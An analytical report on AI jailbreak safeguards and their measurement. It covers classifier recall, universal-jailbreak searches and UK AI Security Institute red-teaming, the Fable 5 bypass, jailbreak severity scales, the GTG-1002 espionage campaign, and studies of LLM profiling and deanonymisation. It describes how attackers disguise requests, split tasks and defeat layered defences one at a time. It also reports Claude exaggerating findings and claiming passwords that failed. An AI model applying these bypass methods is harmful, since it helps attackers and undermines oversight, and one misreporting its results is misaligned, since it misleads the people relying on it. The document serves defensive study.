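The monitor's recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, meaning that of every 1,000 harmful examples, it would miss 52 in biology and 194 in cybersecurity. These figures don't estimate how many real attacks succeed, because OpenAI chose borderline cases and the model might have refused some of them anyway. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

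OpenAI argues that missing a single step matters less than it seems, because serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the monitor missed 19.4% of harmful exchanges, each independently, an attacker would get five in a row past it only about three times in 10,000. But a universal jailbreak would make the misses happen together, so OpenAI focused its testing on finding one.

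It used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take the model hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability, unlike the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude.

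With the initial safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0% of the tasks, down from 83.0%. This is good evidence that the safeguards have some effect, since the search was aimed at beating them. After OpenAI added further protections, the attacker solved none of the tasks with this jailbreak, but that shows only that OpenAI had fixed an attack it already knew about. The purple models also never broke their rule under old suffixes, but they did once researchers searched for new ones.

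Four private testing organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month before launch. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

### What the UK AI Security Institute broke

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI made fixes between rounds. In every round, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak before launch, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

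This is the best evidence that the 0% result doesn't carry over to new attacks, but it doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could do the same in an afternoon, because the testers had unusual access. They could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier testing of its biology safeguards, OpenAI also let the Institute switch off some layers to attack the others separately, and supplied versions of the model with certain protections removed. Such access helps testers find weaknesses before attackers do, but it also means that the time they take is a poor estimate of how long anyone else would need.

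The Institute had similar success with the previous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that six hours of expert work produced a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step ones. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

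Over a longer period, jailbreaking has become slower. Computer Weekly reports that the time the AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference for certain kinds of malicious request, which fits the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies reported. His team also became better at attacking during that time, so defences may have improved more than these figures suggest.

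The more recent results don't clearly extend the trend. Six hours for GPT-5.5 and "hours" for GPT-5.6 don't exceed Davies's seven, although the topics and the testers' access may have differed. Davies thinks defenders are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

For newer models, the public evidence comes mostly from developers. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. The AI Security Institute published a test of Astra that same month, but it examined whether the model carries out unrequested attacks in simulations, so it doesn't confirm or contradict OpenAI's claim.

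### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score above which to block. Suppose the bakery's classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and a plain request for the honey cake recipe scores 90. A threshold of 80 would block it. But if a disguise lowers the score by 30 points, the request scores 60 and gets through. A threshold of 50 would block the disguised request too.

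The gap between 50 and 80 is a *safety margin*, but some harmless requests also score there, such as a home baker asking how much honey a cake can hold before it sinks. If 3% of harmless messages score in that range, the bakery refuses 300 of every 10,000 of them in order to stop this disguise.

Fable 5's classifiers have a wide safety margin, meaning they are supposed to block some requests that are unlikely to be dangerous. Some jailbreaks therefore only get the model to answer requests within that margin. Anthropic says this was true of the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension.

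Anthropic responded by widening the block further. The new classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. When this happens, Anthropic tells users and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI similarly lets users retry on a weaker model. This makes a false alarm much less disruptive, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Using a weaker model this way is safe only if it couldn't do serious harm with the same request.

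A low average refusal rate can hide which users are refused most often. A rate of 0.05% means 500 blocked requests in a million. If 20 requests were real attempts to do harm and the classifier caught 19 of them, the other 481 it blocked would be harmless. Few of these would come from people asking about holidays or homework. Sharma and colleagues found that over-refusal rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A wide margin therefore most affects chemists, biologists and security engineers, who are also the people most likely to use the model's knowledge well.

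### Whether the layers fail together

Several imperfect layers can add up to a strong defence, but only if they make different mistakes. If they fail independently:

P(attack succeeds) = P(model complies) × P(prompt check misses) × P(reply check misses)

With a 20% chance of failure at each layer, the result is 0.8%. If the same attacks fool all three, it stays at 20%.

OpenAI's recall figures suggest that its prompt and reply checks tend to miss the same harmful examples, which isn't surprising when the same monitor performs both. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7% of harmful examples when judging prompts and 89.7% when judging replies. If the misses were independent, only 1.3% of examples (12.3% × 10.3%) would escape both checks, but 5.2% did. In cybersecurity, the monitor caught 74.9% when judging prompts and 79.8% when judging replies, so independence would predict that 5.1% would escape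 both, but 19.4% did. Judging the prompt as well as the reply hardly helped there, since judging the reply alone missed 20.2%. This comparison assumes that OpenAI used the same examples throughout and counted one as caught if either check flagged it.

Combining different kinds of safeguards works better than combining similar ones. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with one classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. However, they chose the best mix using the same exchanges on which they reported the results, which slightly inflates its measured performance, and none of the attacks were designed to beat a probe.

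Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily control a model's internal activations. This is plausible when the attacker can only type prompts into a chat window. But when a model's weights are published, attackers can simply delete the probe, and they have already found ways to make activations look harmless.

OpenAI trains Sol's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This is sensible, but an attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt can still defeat the layers one at a time. Suppose each of three layers lets through one in 100 variations of an attack. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about a million tries to get past all three, while one who knows which layer stopped it, and can get past each layer without undoing progress on the others, needs about 300. The Institute's testers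 were much closer to the second case, which may be one reason they needed only hours. Ordinary users get some of this information too, because a refusal in the model's own words looks different from a reply that stops halfway.

Layers of safeguards can also fail for reasons unrelated to how a prompt is worded. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause turned out to be a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

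When someone poses as a pastry chef, another classifier that reads the conversation adds little protection, because the message that fools the model can also fool the classifier. An identity check adds more because it fails for a different reason, for example if the impostor steals a real employee's account.

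## Judging what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker

Skilled testers can usually jailbreak a model if they keep trying for long enough. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an essay in a security newsletter, cites a proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If every model has some prompt that breaks it, a successful jailbreak is weak evidence of danger, because the prompt may be very hard to find and the answer may be of little use.

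Suppose a customer tricks the bakery's assistant into revealing the honey cake recipe. If the bakery's founder printed that recipe in a local newspaper in 1994, the safeguard has still failed, but the trick only saved the customer from looking it up in a library. If the founder never published the recipe, the same trick gives a rival bakery something it couldn't get anywhere else.

The difference between the two cases is *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have. A rough formula shows where it enters:

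added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here N is the number of people who use the jailbreak in an attack, p₁ is each person's chance of success with the jailbroken model, p₀ is their chance with existing tools, and H is the harm from one successful attack. If 200 people use a jailbreak that raises their chance of success from 10% to 11%, the result is two extra successful attacks. If five people use one that raises it from 1% to 61%, the result is three. Published attack success rates affect p₁ but not p₀, which depends on what other tools are available.

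### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was largely about p₀. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, got past Fable 5's safeguards by rephrasing a simulated attack as a request to fix code, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

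The US government learned of Amazon's report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after their release. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

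Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return to selected US organisations. In a letter that day, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had brought "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

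### Could weaker models have done the same?

Anthropic's main argument is that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's own tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Techzine points out that Kimi K2.7 is open source, so people could have used it to look for such flaws without access to Fable 5.

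If this is right, p₁ − p₀ was about zero, and the suspension denied attackers nothing. The new classifier is then hard to justify by the reported technique's uplift alone, because it blocks something other models will do and interrupts more harmless coding. It may still stop more dangerous variants of the technique.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, because its newest product was off the market. But its claim is more credible because Amazon and the government had the same evidence and could have contradicted it, and because other researchers can get most of the models it names.

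Still, reproducing a result is easier than finding it. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can show a weaker model the right few hundred lines of code, but an attacker may have to search millions. Anthropic's post doesn't describe how much help the weaker models received. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In another codebase, the same technique might have found harder vulnerabilities that weaker models would have missed.

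The government's public statements don't settle what the bypass gave an attacker. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he didn't address that question. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, the order is harder to explain.

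A better argument for the order is based on what the model could do without its safeguards. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A minor bypass might be the first sign that a serious one is achievable, and a serious one could help attackers enormously. But officials could have made this argument on the day of release, since Anthropic said at launch that it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Amazon's report was new evidence only to the extent that it showed the safeguards were weaker than expected.

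Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor at most, though it admits knowing very little about the details. It also mentions a claim that the US National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. Mythos is the less restricted model, so the claim supports the worry about the capabilities the safeguards were holding back, but it doesn't show that Amazon's technique released any of them.

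Smaller disputes like this are common. AI Frontiers reports that companies contest the severity of problems found even by FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release, and decide themselves when to fix them. Without an agreed measure of severity, the company, which has a product to defend, usually settles the dispute.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores for four factors.

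**Capability gain** is another name for uplift. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up existing experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed vulnerabilities and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out.

**Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on, so a universal jailbreak scores higher than a narrow one. Breadth matters because real attacks have several steps, and a technique that unlocks only one leaves the attacker to do the rest.

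**Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Skill here means skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity. A jailbreak can rate low on one and high on the other. For example, it might take weeks of expert prompting but produce an attack that few human hackers could write.

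**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score, and a jailbreak gets zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential.

Anthropic adds the four scores together and converts the total to a level. Adding makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers behind them:

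log(a × b) = log a + log b

If each point doubled the danger, for example, a jailbreak with a total of 10 would be eight times as dangerous as one with a total of 7. Multiplying the danger with each point fits Anthropic's description of the scale as logarithmic in spirit, and it roughly matches the formula for added harm, where a larger N makes any given uplift worse. But Anthropic offers no data showing that a point on one axis is worth the same as a point on another.

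If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the other scores are not added and it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. In the formula, p₁ − p₀ is then zero, so the size of N makes no difference.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. Getting a model to explain a standard database attack that common tutorials already cover is rated CJS-0.

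Assessors may raise a jailbreak above its calculated level but may not lower it. They might raise it because one of its outputs is dangerous enough by itself, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it because there is no quick fix, or because the jailbreak can be combined with other known weaknesses.

The rule against lowering a level only partly limits how far a company can play down a finding, because somebody still has to score the capability gain, and the rating depends heavily on that score. In the Fable 5 case, the capability gain was in dispute. Anthropic's tests imply a score of zero, which would make Amazon's technique CJS-0. An assessor who thought the weaker models had received too much help might give it a 1 instead. Scoring would then continue, and the technique would get more points for needing only a simple request and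 for appearing in the press.

### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Capability gain depends on the tools available when the assessor scores the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in logging software that a vast number of servers used. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The attacker would have had a way into undefended servers around the world. Anthropic therefore rates this hypothetical jailbreak as severe, and the discovery also seems to be the kind of single output that justifies raising the level further. If someone jailbroke a present-day model and got the same answer, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

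The model does the same thing in both cases, so p₁ is unchanged, but p₀ for this task has risen from close to zero in 2021 to close to one now. A severity score therefore needs a date, because an old score can overstate a jailbreak's danger even if nobody has fixed it.

A moving baseline can understate what jailbreaks give attackers when several companies' models are equally weak. Suppose two models can both find a certain kind of flaw, no other tool can, and attackers have jailbroken both. Each company can truthfully say that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because attackers could use the other one. Both jailbreaks then score zero, even though attackers would lose the ability if both companies fixed their models. FAR.AI makes a related point in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model".

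The baseline is still useful, because without one a developer would have to treat help with a textbook exercise as seriously as the discovery of an unknown flaw. But assessors could also ask what would happen if every developer fixed the same weakness. That could help a lot if only a few commercial models have the ability, but it would usually change little if open-weight models already provide it, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

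### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework later in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though without confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

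The Forum scores four similar qualities from 0 to 3. It groups the first two in the table as the severity of a jailbreak and the other two as its likelihood.

| Quality | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
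| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by a skilled person | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Anthropic defines the top score for capability gain by comparing the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without its safeguards. The Forum's comparison is easier to test, because a developer can run the unguarded model on the same tasks. It also accounts for disguises that make a model less capable, as some of those tested on Claude did.

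Capability gain also has more influence in the Forum's version, where it sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. In Anthropic's draft, top scores for breadth, ease and discoverability can partly make up for a small gain. The Forum's ceiling presumably prevents that, which seems right for a jailbreak that is famous and easy to use but gives attackers little.

The Forum warns that a jailbreak that scores zero can still do harm. Tom's Hardware gives the example of getting a model to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak scores zero unless it produces a better attack than an attacker could buy. The victim's website still goes down, and the developer should deal with the misuse under its ordinary policies.

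Both scales cover only cybersecurity. A similar scale for biology would be much harder to apply, because an assessor can check in minutes whether a scanner finds a software flaw but can't so easily check what a novice could achieve in a laboratory.

Resilient Cyber raises a more basic objection, based on long experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS to decide what to fix first, but the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The essay cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a method that considers more context.

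A jailbreak scale could repeat this mistake. A jailbreak can expose a recipe if the bakery's assistant only answers questions, but the same jailbreak could empty the bakery's account if the assistant can also pay suppliers. None of the four axes in either scale measures what the model has access to, and a developer often can't know this, because its customers connect the model to their own systems. Each customer would have to assess that access itself, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, just as most never adapted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

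Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It prefers a neutral organisation such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is building a broader scoring system for AI. The essay's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest too, but the conflict of interest the essay describes is real.

### An espionage campaign

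In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. By its account, the group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them, with Claude doing 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small jobs that each looked like routine technical work. Both are among the most common ways to disguise a harmful request. The campaign suggests that attackers don't need an unusual jailbreak if a model can't distinguish a security tester from a spy.

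If Anthropic's account is accurate, the jailbreak mainly saved the group labour. The group relied largely on standard hacking tools and probably had people who could have carried out the same steps by hand, but Claude let a few of them attack many organisations at once. An assessor who checked only whether the model had revealed a secret technique would have found almost no uplift. Anthropic's later scale avoids this error because it also gives a high capability score to a jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts.

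Outside security researchers doubted parts of the story. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that normally accompany such a report, such as the addresses and files the attackers used, so other defenders couldn't check its account or look for the same intruders. Some researchers also argued that conventional software had automated much of this work for years. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The disclosure served Anthropic's interests by advertising Claude's abilities, but it also admitted that Claude's safeguards had failed.

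The figure of 80% to 90% is the share of the work that Claude did, so it also doesn't measure uplift, which depends on what the group would have achieved without Claude. The uplift was small if the operators could have automated most of the same steps with older software, but considerable if they would have had to drop 25 of the thirty targets. Nobody outside the group can observe what would have happened without Claude.

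### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure how much a model helps by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026, in which 153 novices carried out biology laboratory tasks either with help from language models or with only the internet. Among those with a model, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without one.

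This is evidence against the assumption that a capable chatbot turns a beginner into a competent biologist. A model can score well on written biology questions and still be of limited use to someone whose cell cultures keep dying, because much laboratory skill is practical and hard to put into words.

However, the percentages reflect very few successes. They are consistent with four successes among 77 people who used a model and five among 76 who did not. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points in favour of the internet to about seven in favour of the models. Even if the models roughly doubled the true success rate, this result could still have occurred by chance.

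Completing a whole series of tasks is also a demanding measure that can hide improvements in the individual steps. Suppose a procedure has five independent steps and a novice has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The chance of finishing is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If a model raises the chance for each step to 65%, the chance of finishing becomes 11.6%. In groups the size of the trial's, about nine people would finish instead of six, a difference the trial couldn't reliably detect. In the trial, the group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although these differences could also be due to chance.

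The age of the models also limits the result. The participants used models from mid-2025, about a year before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A trial like this takes months to run and analyse, so attackers have newer models by the time the results appear. A finding of little uplift is therefore more reliable as a description of the models tested than as a reason to relax the safeguards on newer ones.

The trial also tested only beginners. Someone with a laboratory and years of training doesn't need to learn how to keep cells alive, but might gain much more from a model that can explain why an advanced experiment failed. GTG-1002 was probably closer to this experienced user, since its operators seem to have been skilled before they used Claude. A developer who tests uplift only on novices could miss how much a jailbreak helps the people best able to use it.

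## Testing what can be inferred about users from their conversations

The danger of profiling, like that of a jailbreak, depends partly on what the attacker could already do without the model. A patient person could always work out roughly where a stranger lived by reading their forum posts. A language model adds to the danger if it does this more accurately than a person, or cheaply enough to profile everyone on the forum. Researchers have measured both accuracy and cost, but the accuracy figures depend heavily on how they established the right answers.

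### How the test works

The tester needs text written by people whose age, location and other attributes are already known. A model reads the text and gives its best guess for each attribute, often with two alternatives. First-guess accuracy is the share of best guesses that are right, and top-three accuracy is the share of cases in which any of the three guesses is right.

Both figures need comparing with what guessing would score. If 80 of 100 authors are men, a program that always answers "male" scores 80%, so a model that scores 85% has inferred little from the text. Top-three accuracy is uninformative when an attribute has only three possible values, because three different guesses always include the right one. Comparing the model with human readers shows whether it infers more than people do or just works faster.

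Accuracy also leaves out the attributes that the model doesn't attempt:

share of profile recovered = share of attributes attempted × accuracy

A model that guesses nine of 21 attributes and gets seven right has an accuracy of 78%, but it has recovered only a third of the profile.

### GPT-4 and 520 Reddit users

In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes of Reddit users from their comments. They used 520 real profiles, with comments from forums where people tend to mention personal matters. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time. It was right about sex 97.8% of the time, location 86.2%, age 78.3% and income 62.5%. The researchers estimated that the models cost about 1/100 as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

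The researchers had no access to the users' real details, so they labelled the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from and could look things up online, while the models could do neither. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful readers, not with the facts. If the researchers and GPT-4 both mistook a woman for a man, GPT-4's answer counted as correct. The test also couldn't show a model outperforming people, since people had set the answers.

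The test scored only the 1,066 labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" about, out of 4,160 possible combinations of user and attribute. GPT-4's correct first guesses therefore covered about 22% of the combinations. For the remaining attributes, the comments either contained no clue or contained one that the labellers missed.

Staab and colleagues also simulated the friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to draw out personal details. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users in 224 conversations, and the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. For sex, it was right 67.9% of the time, not far above the roughly 50% expected by chance.

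### Why refusal training missed it

A request to profile someone looks like ordinary text analysis. A stalker might ask a model to estimate the age of a message's author, but so might a historian with an unsigned letter or a moderator who suspects that a child has joined an adult forum. The request contains no dangerous words, and the answer may be a single number, so training aimed at dangerous or offensive output tends not to cover it.

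In the 2023 test, Llama 2 refused none of the requests, while Google's PaLM 2 models refused the most, at 10.7%. Many of the requests Google's models refused included comments about subjects such as domestic violence, so those subjects may have triggered the refusals rather than the profiling.

### Chat logs with the disclosures taken out

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post on a public forum. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The donors gave their age and country in a survey, and the donation platform had a record of their gender, so the ground truth is more reliable than a reader's impression.

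Of the 1.24 million donated messages, 34.5% contained personal information, most often about work, education or daily habits. For the inference test, a model first removed messages in which users directly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Llama 3.3 70B then inferred each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

Zaman and Garimella scored the results with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's answers that are right:

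F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the model answered "Pakistan", it was right 98% of the time, but it found only 53% of the Pakistani users, so its F1 for Pakistan was 0.69. The table gives averages weighted by group size and compares the model with a baseline that always gives the most common answer and with a conventional classifier trained on features of the histories.

| Attribute | Commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
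|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The model barely beat the conventional classifier at predicting age, and it identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It predicted gender correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 66% for answering "male" for everyone. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, often citing an interest in technical subjects as a reason in its written explanations.

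The result for country is the strongest, but the model may not have deduced it from subtle clues. The filter's list of direct statements didn't include country. The paper's introduction also describes software that removed place names, but its methods section describes using it only to count disclosures. Some users may therefore have named their own city in the text that the model read. Brazilians were also easy to recognise because they wrote in Portuguese. The study is good evidence that this sort of clean-up leaves a lot of identifying information in the text, but weaker evidence that a model can work out a user's country from style and topic alone.

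Zaman and Garimella also report that gender and country could typically be inferred from just the first 5% of a user's history. The gender figure overstates how easily gender can be inferred, because a model that assumes every user is male until something suggests otherwise will be right about the men from the start. For women, the typical figure was 20%.

For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers could compare the chat logs with Google and YouTube histories. The chat logs revealed more about age, education and voting preference, while searches revealed more about gender, religion and income. Chat logs are therefore a new source for profiling, about as informative as the existing ones.

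The donors had mostly been asking for help, and nobody had tried to draw personal details out of them. The researchers later instructed a model to infer those details from the logs. The result shows what an advertiser, a thief or anyone else holding the logs could infer, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made the same inferences while it was answering.

### Conversations about mental health

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, simulated conversations instead of using real people's. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a conversation with GPT-5.4 as the chatbot. They instructed the simulated users to treat personal information as private by default. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation, without the profile, and tried to infer 21 attributes. The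 correct answers came from the survey.

The model tried to infer about nine of the 21 attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of these, and its top three guesses included the right answer for 94.3%. On average, it recovered 33% of each profile with one guess per attribute and 41% with three. In the most extreme case, it recovered 11 attributes with one guess and 15 with three. The resulting profile described a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree, a child at home and a clinical job in a hospital, who had depression and an anxiety disorder.

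Wang, Keedy and colleagues report that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental-health attributes, but the model inferred much less than this near-perfect score suggests. The count allows three guesses, and one of the attributes was a distress level with only three possible values, so three different guesses would always include the right one. The model's first guess at the distress level was right 64.8% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, since the researchers had chosen equal numbers of people at each level, so the model did learn something from the conversations.

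The simulated users also disclosed different things from real people. The researchers compared the conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found that both gave evidence of about nine attributes on average. But the severity of the person's depression was apparent in 85.8% of the simulated conversations and 27.4% of the real ones, while the person's sex was apparent in 25.4% of the simulated conversations and 85.8% of the real ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much these conversations reveal about mental health and understates how much they reveal about who the person is.

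### How much ordinary use gives away

All of these tests instruct a model to profile someone. They measure what can be inferred from the text, which sets an upper limit on what a chatbot could infer in passing, but not what it infers without being asked. Measuring that requires examining the model's internal representation of the user.

An older experiment at least separates ordinary conversation from conversation designed to extract information. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 people exchange 15 messages each with a GPT-4 chatbot and then complete a standard personality questionnaire. The researchers compared the questionnaire results with GPT-4's personality ratings from the transcripts.

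The ratings had an average correlation with the questionnaire scores of 0.443 when the chatbot had secret instructions to assess the user's personality, 0.218 when its instructions were only to get to know the user, and 0.117 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the scores that the ratings account for, which is about 20%, 5% and 1%.

Ordinary use therefore revealed very little about personality, though a history covering months would contain far more than 15 messages. Personality is also harder to infer than a fact such as where someone lives. Users rated the chatbot secretly assessing them as no less pleasant or natural than the one getting to know them, so they would probably not notice a chatbot profiling them.

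### From a profile to a name

Staab and colleagues gave the model all of a user's comments at once. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the work among four agents, which are copies of a model with different jobs. One plans, one collects posts, one extracts personal details, and one checks the growing profile for contradictions. The agents work through the posts ten at a time.

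The researchers compared the two methods on SynthPAI, a collection of comments by 300 invented users whose attributes are known. With GPT-4, dividing the work raised accuracy from 69.4% to 80.6% for age and from 73.9% to 95.4% for occupation. For both attributes, this helped more than using a newer model, as GPT-5 with the older method reached only 71.9% for age and 78.2% for occupation.

On 250 real Reddit accounts, the agents inferred an average of 86 details per user. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details and agreed with every one that the system had rated as high-confidence. They could not check with the users, though, so a user who had lied or joked about their job could have misled both the system and the researchers.

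Tests on Twitter accounts were more reliable because the researchers could check GPT-4's inferences about academics and doctoral students against those people's public web pages. They were right 88% to 90% of the time for these two groups. Each profile cost about 59 cents and took 30 seconds to produce, while a person would need about an hour.

A profile does more damage once it is linked to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and mostly gave no name for the others. This cost $1 to $4 per user.

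The ground truth here is reliable because the users had identified themselves. But people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they are much easier to identify than most anonymous users. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but couldn't confirm them.

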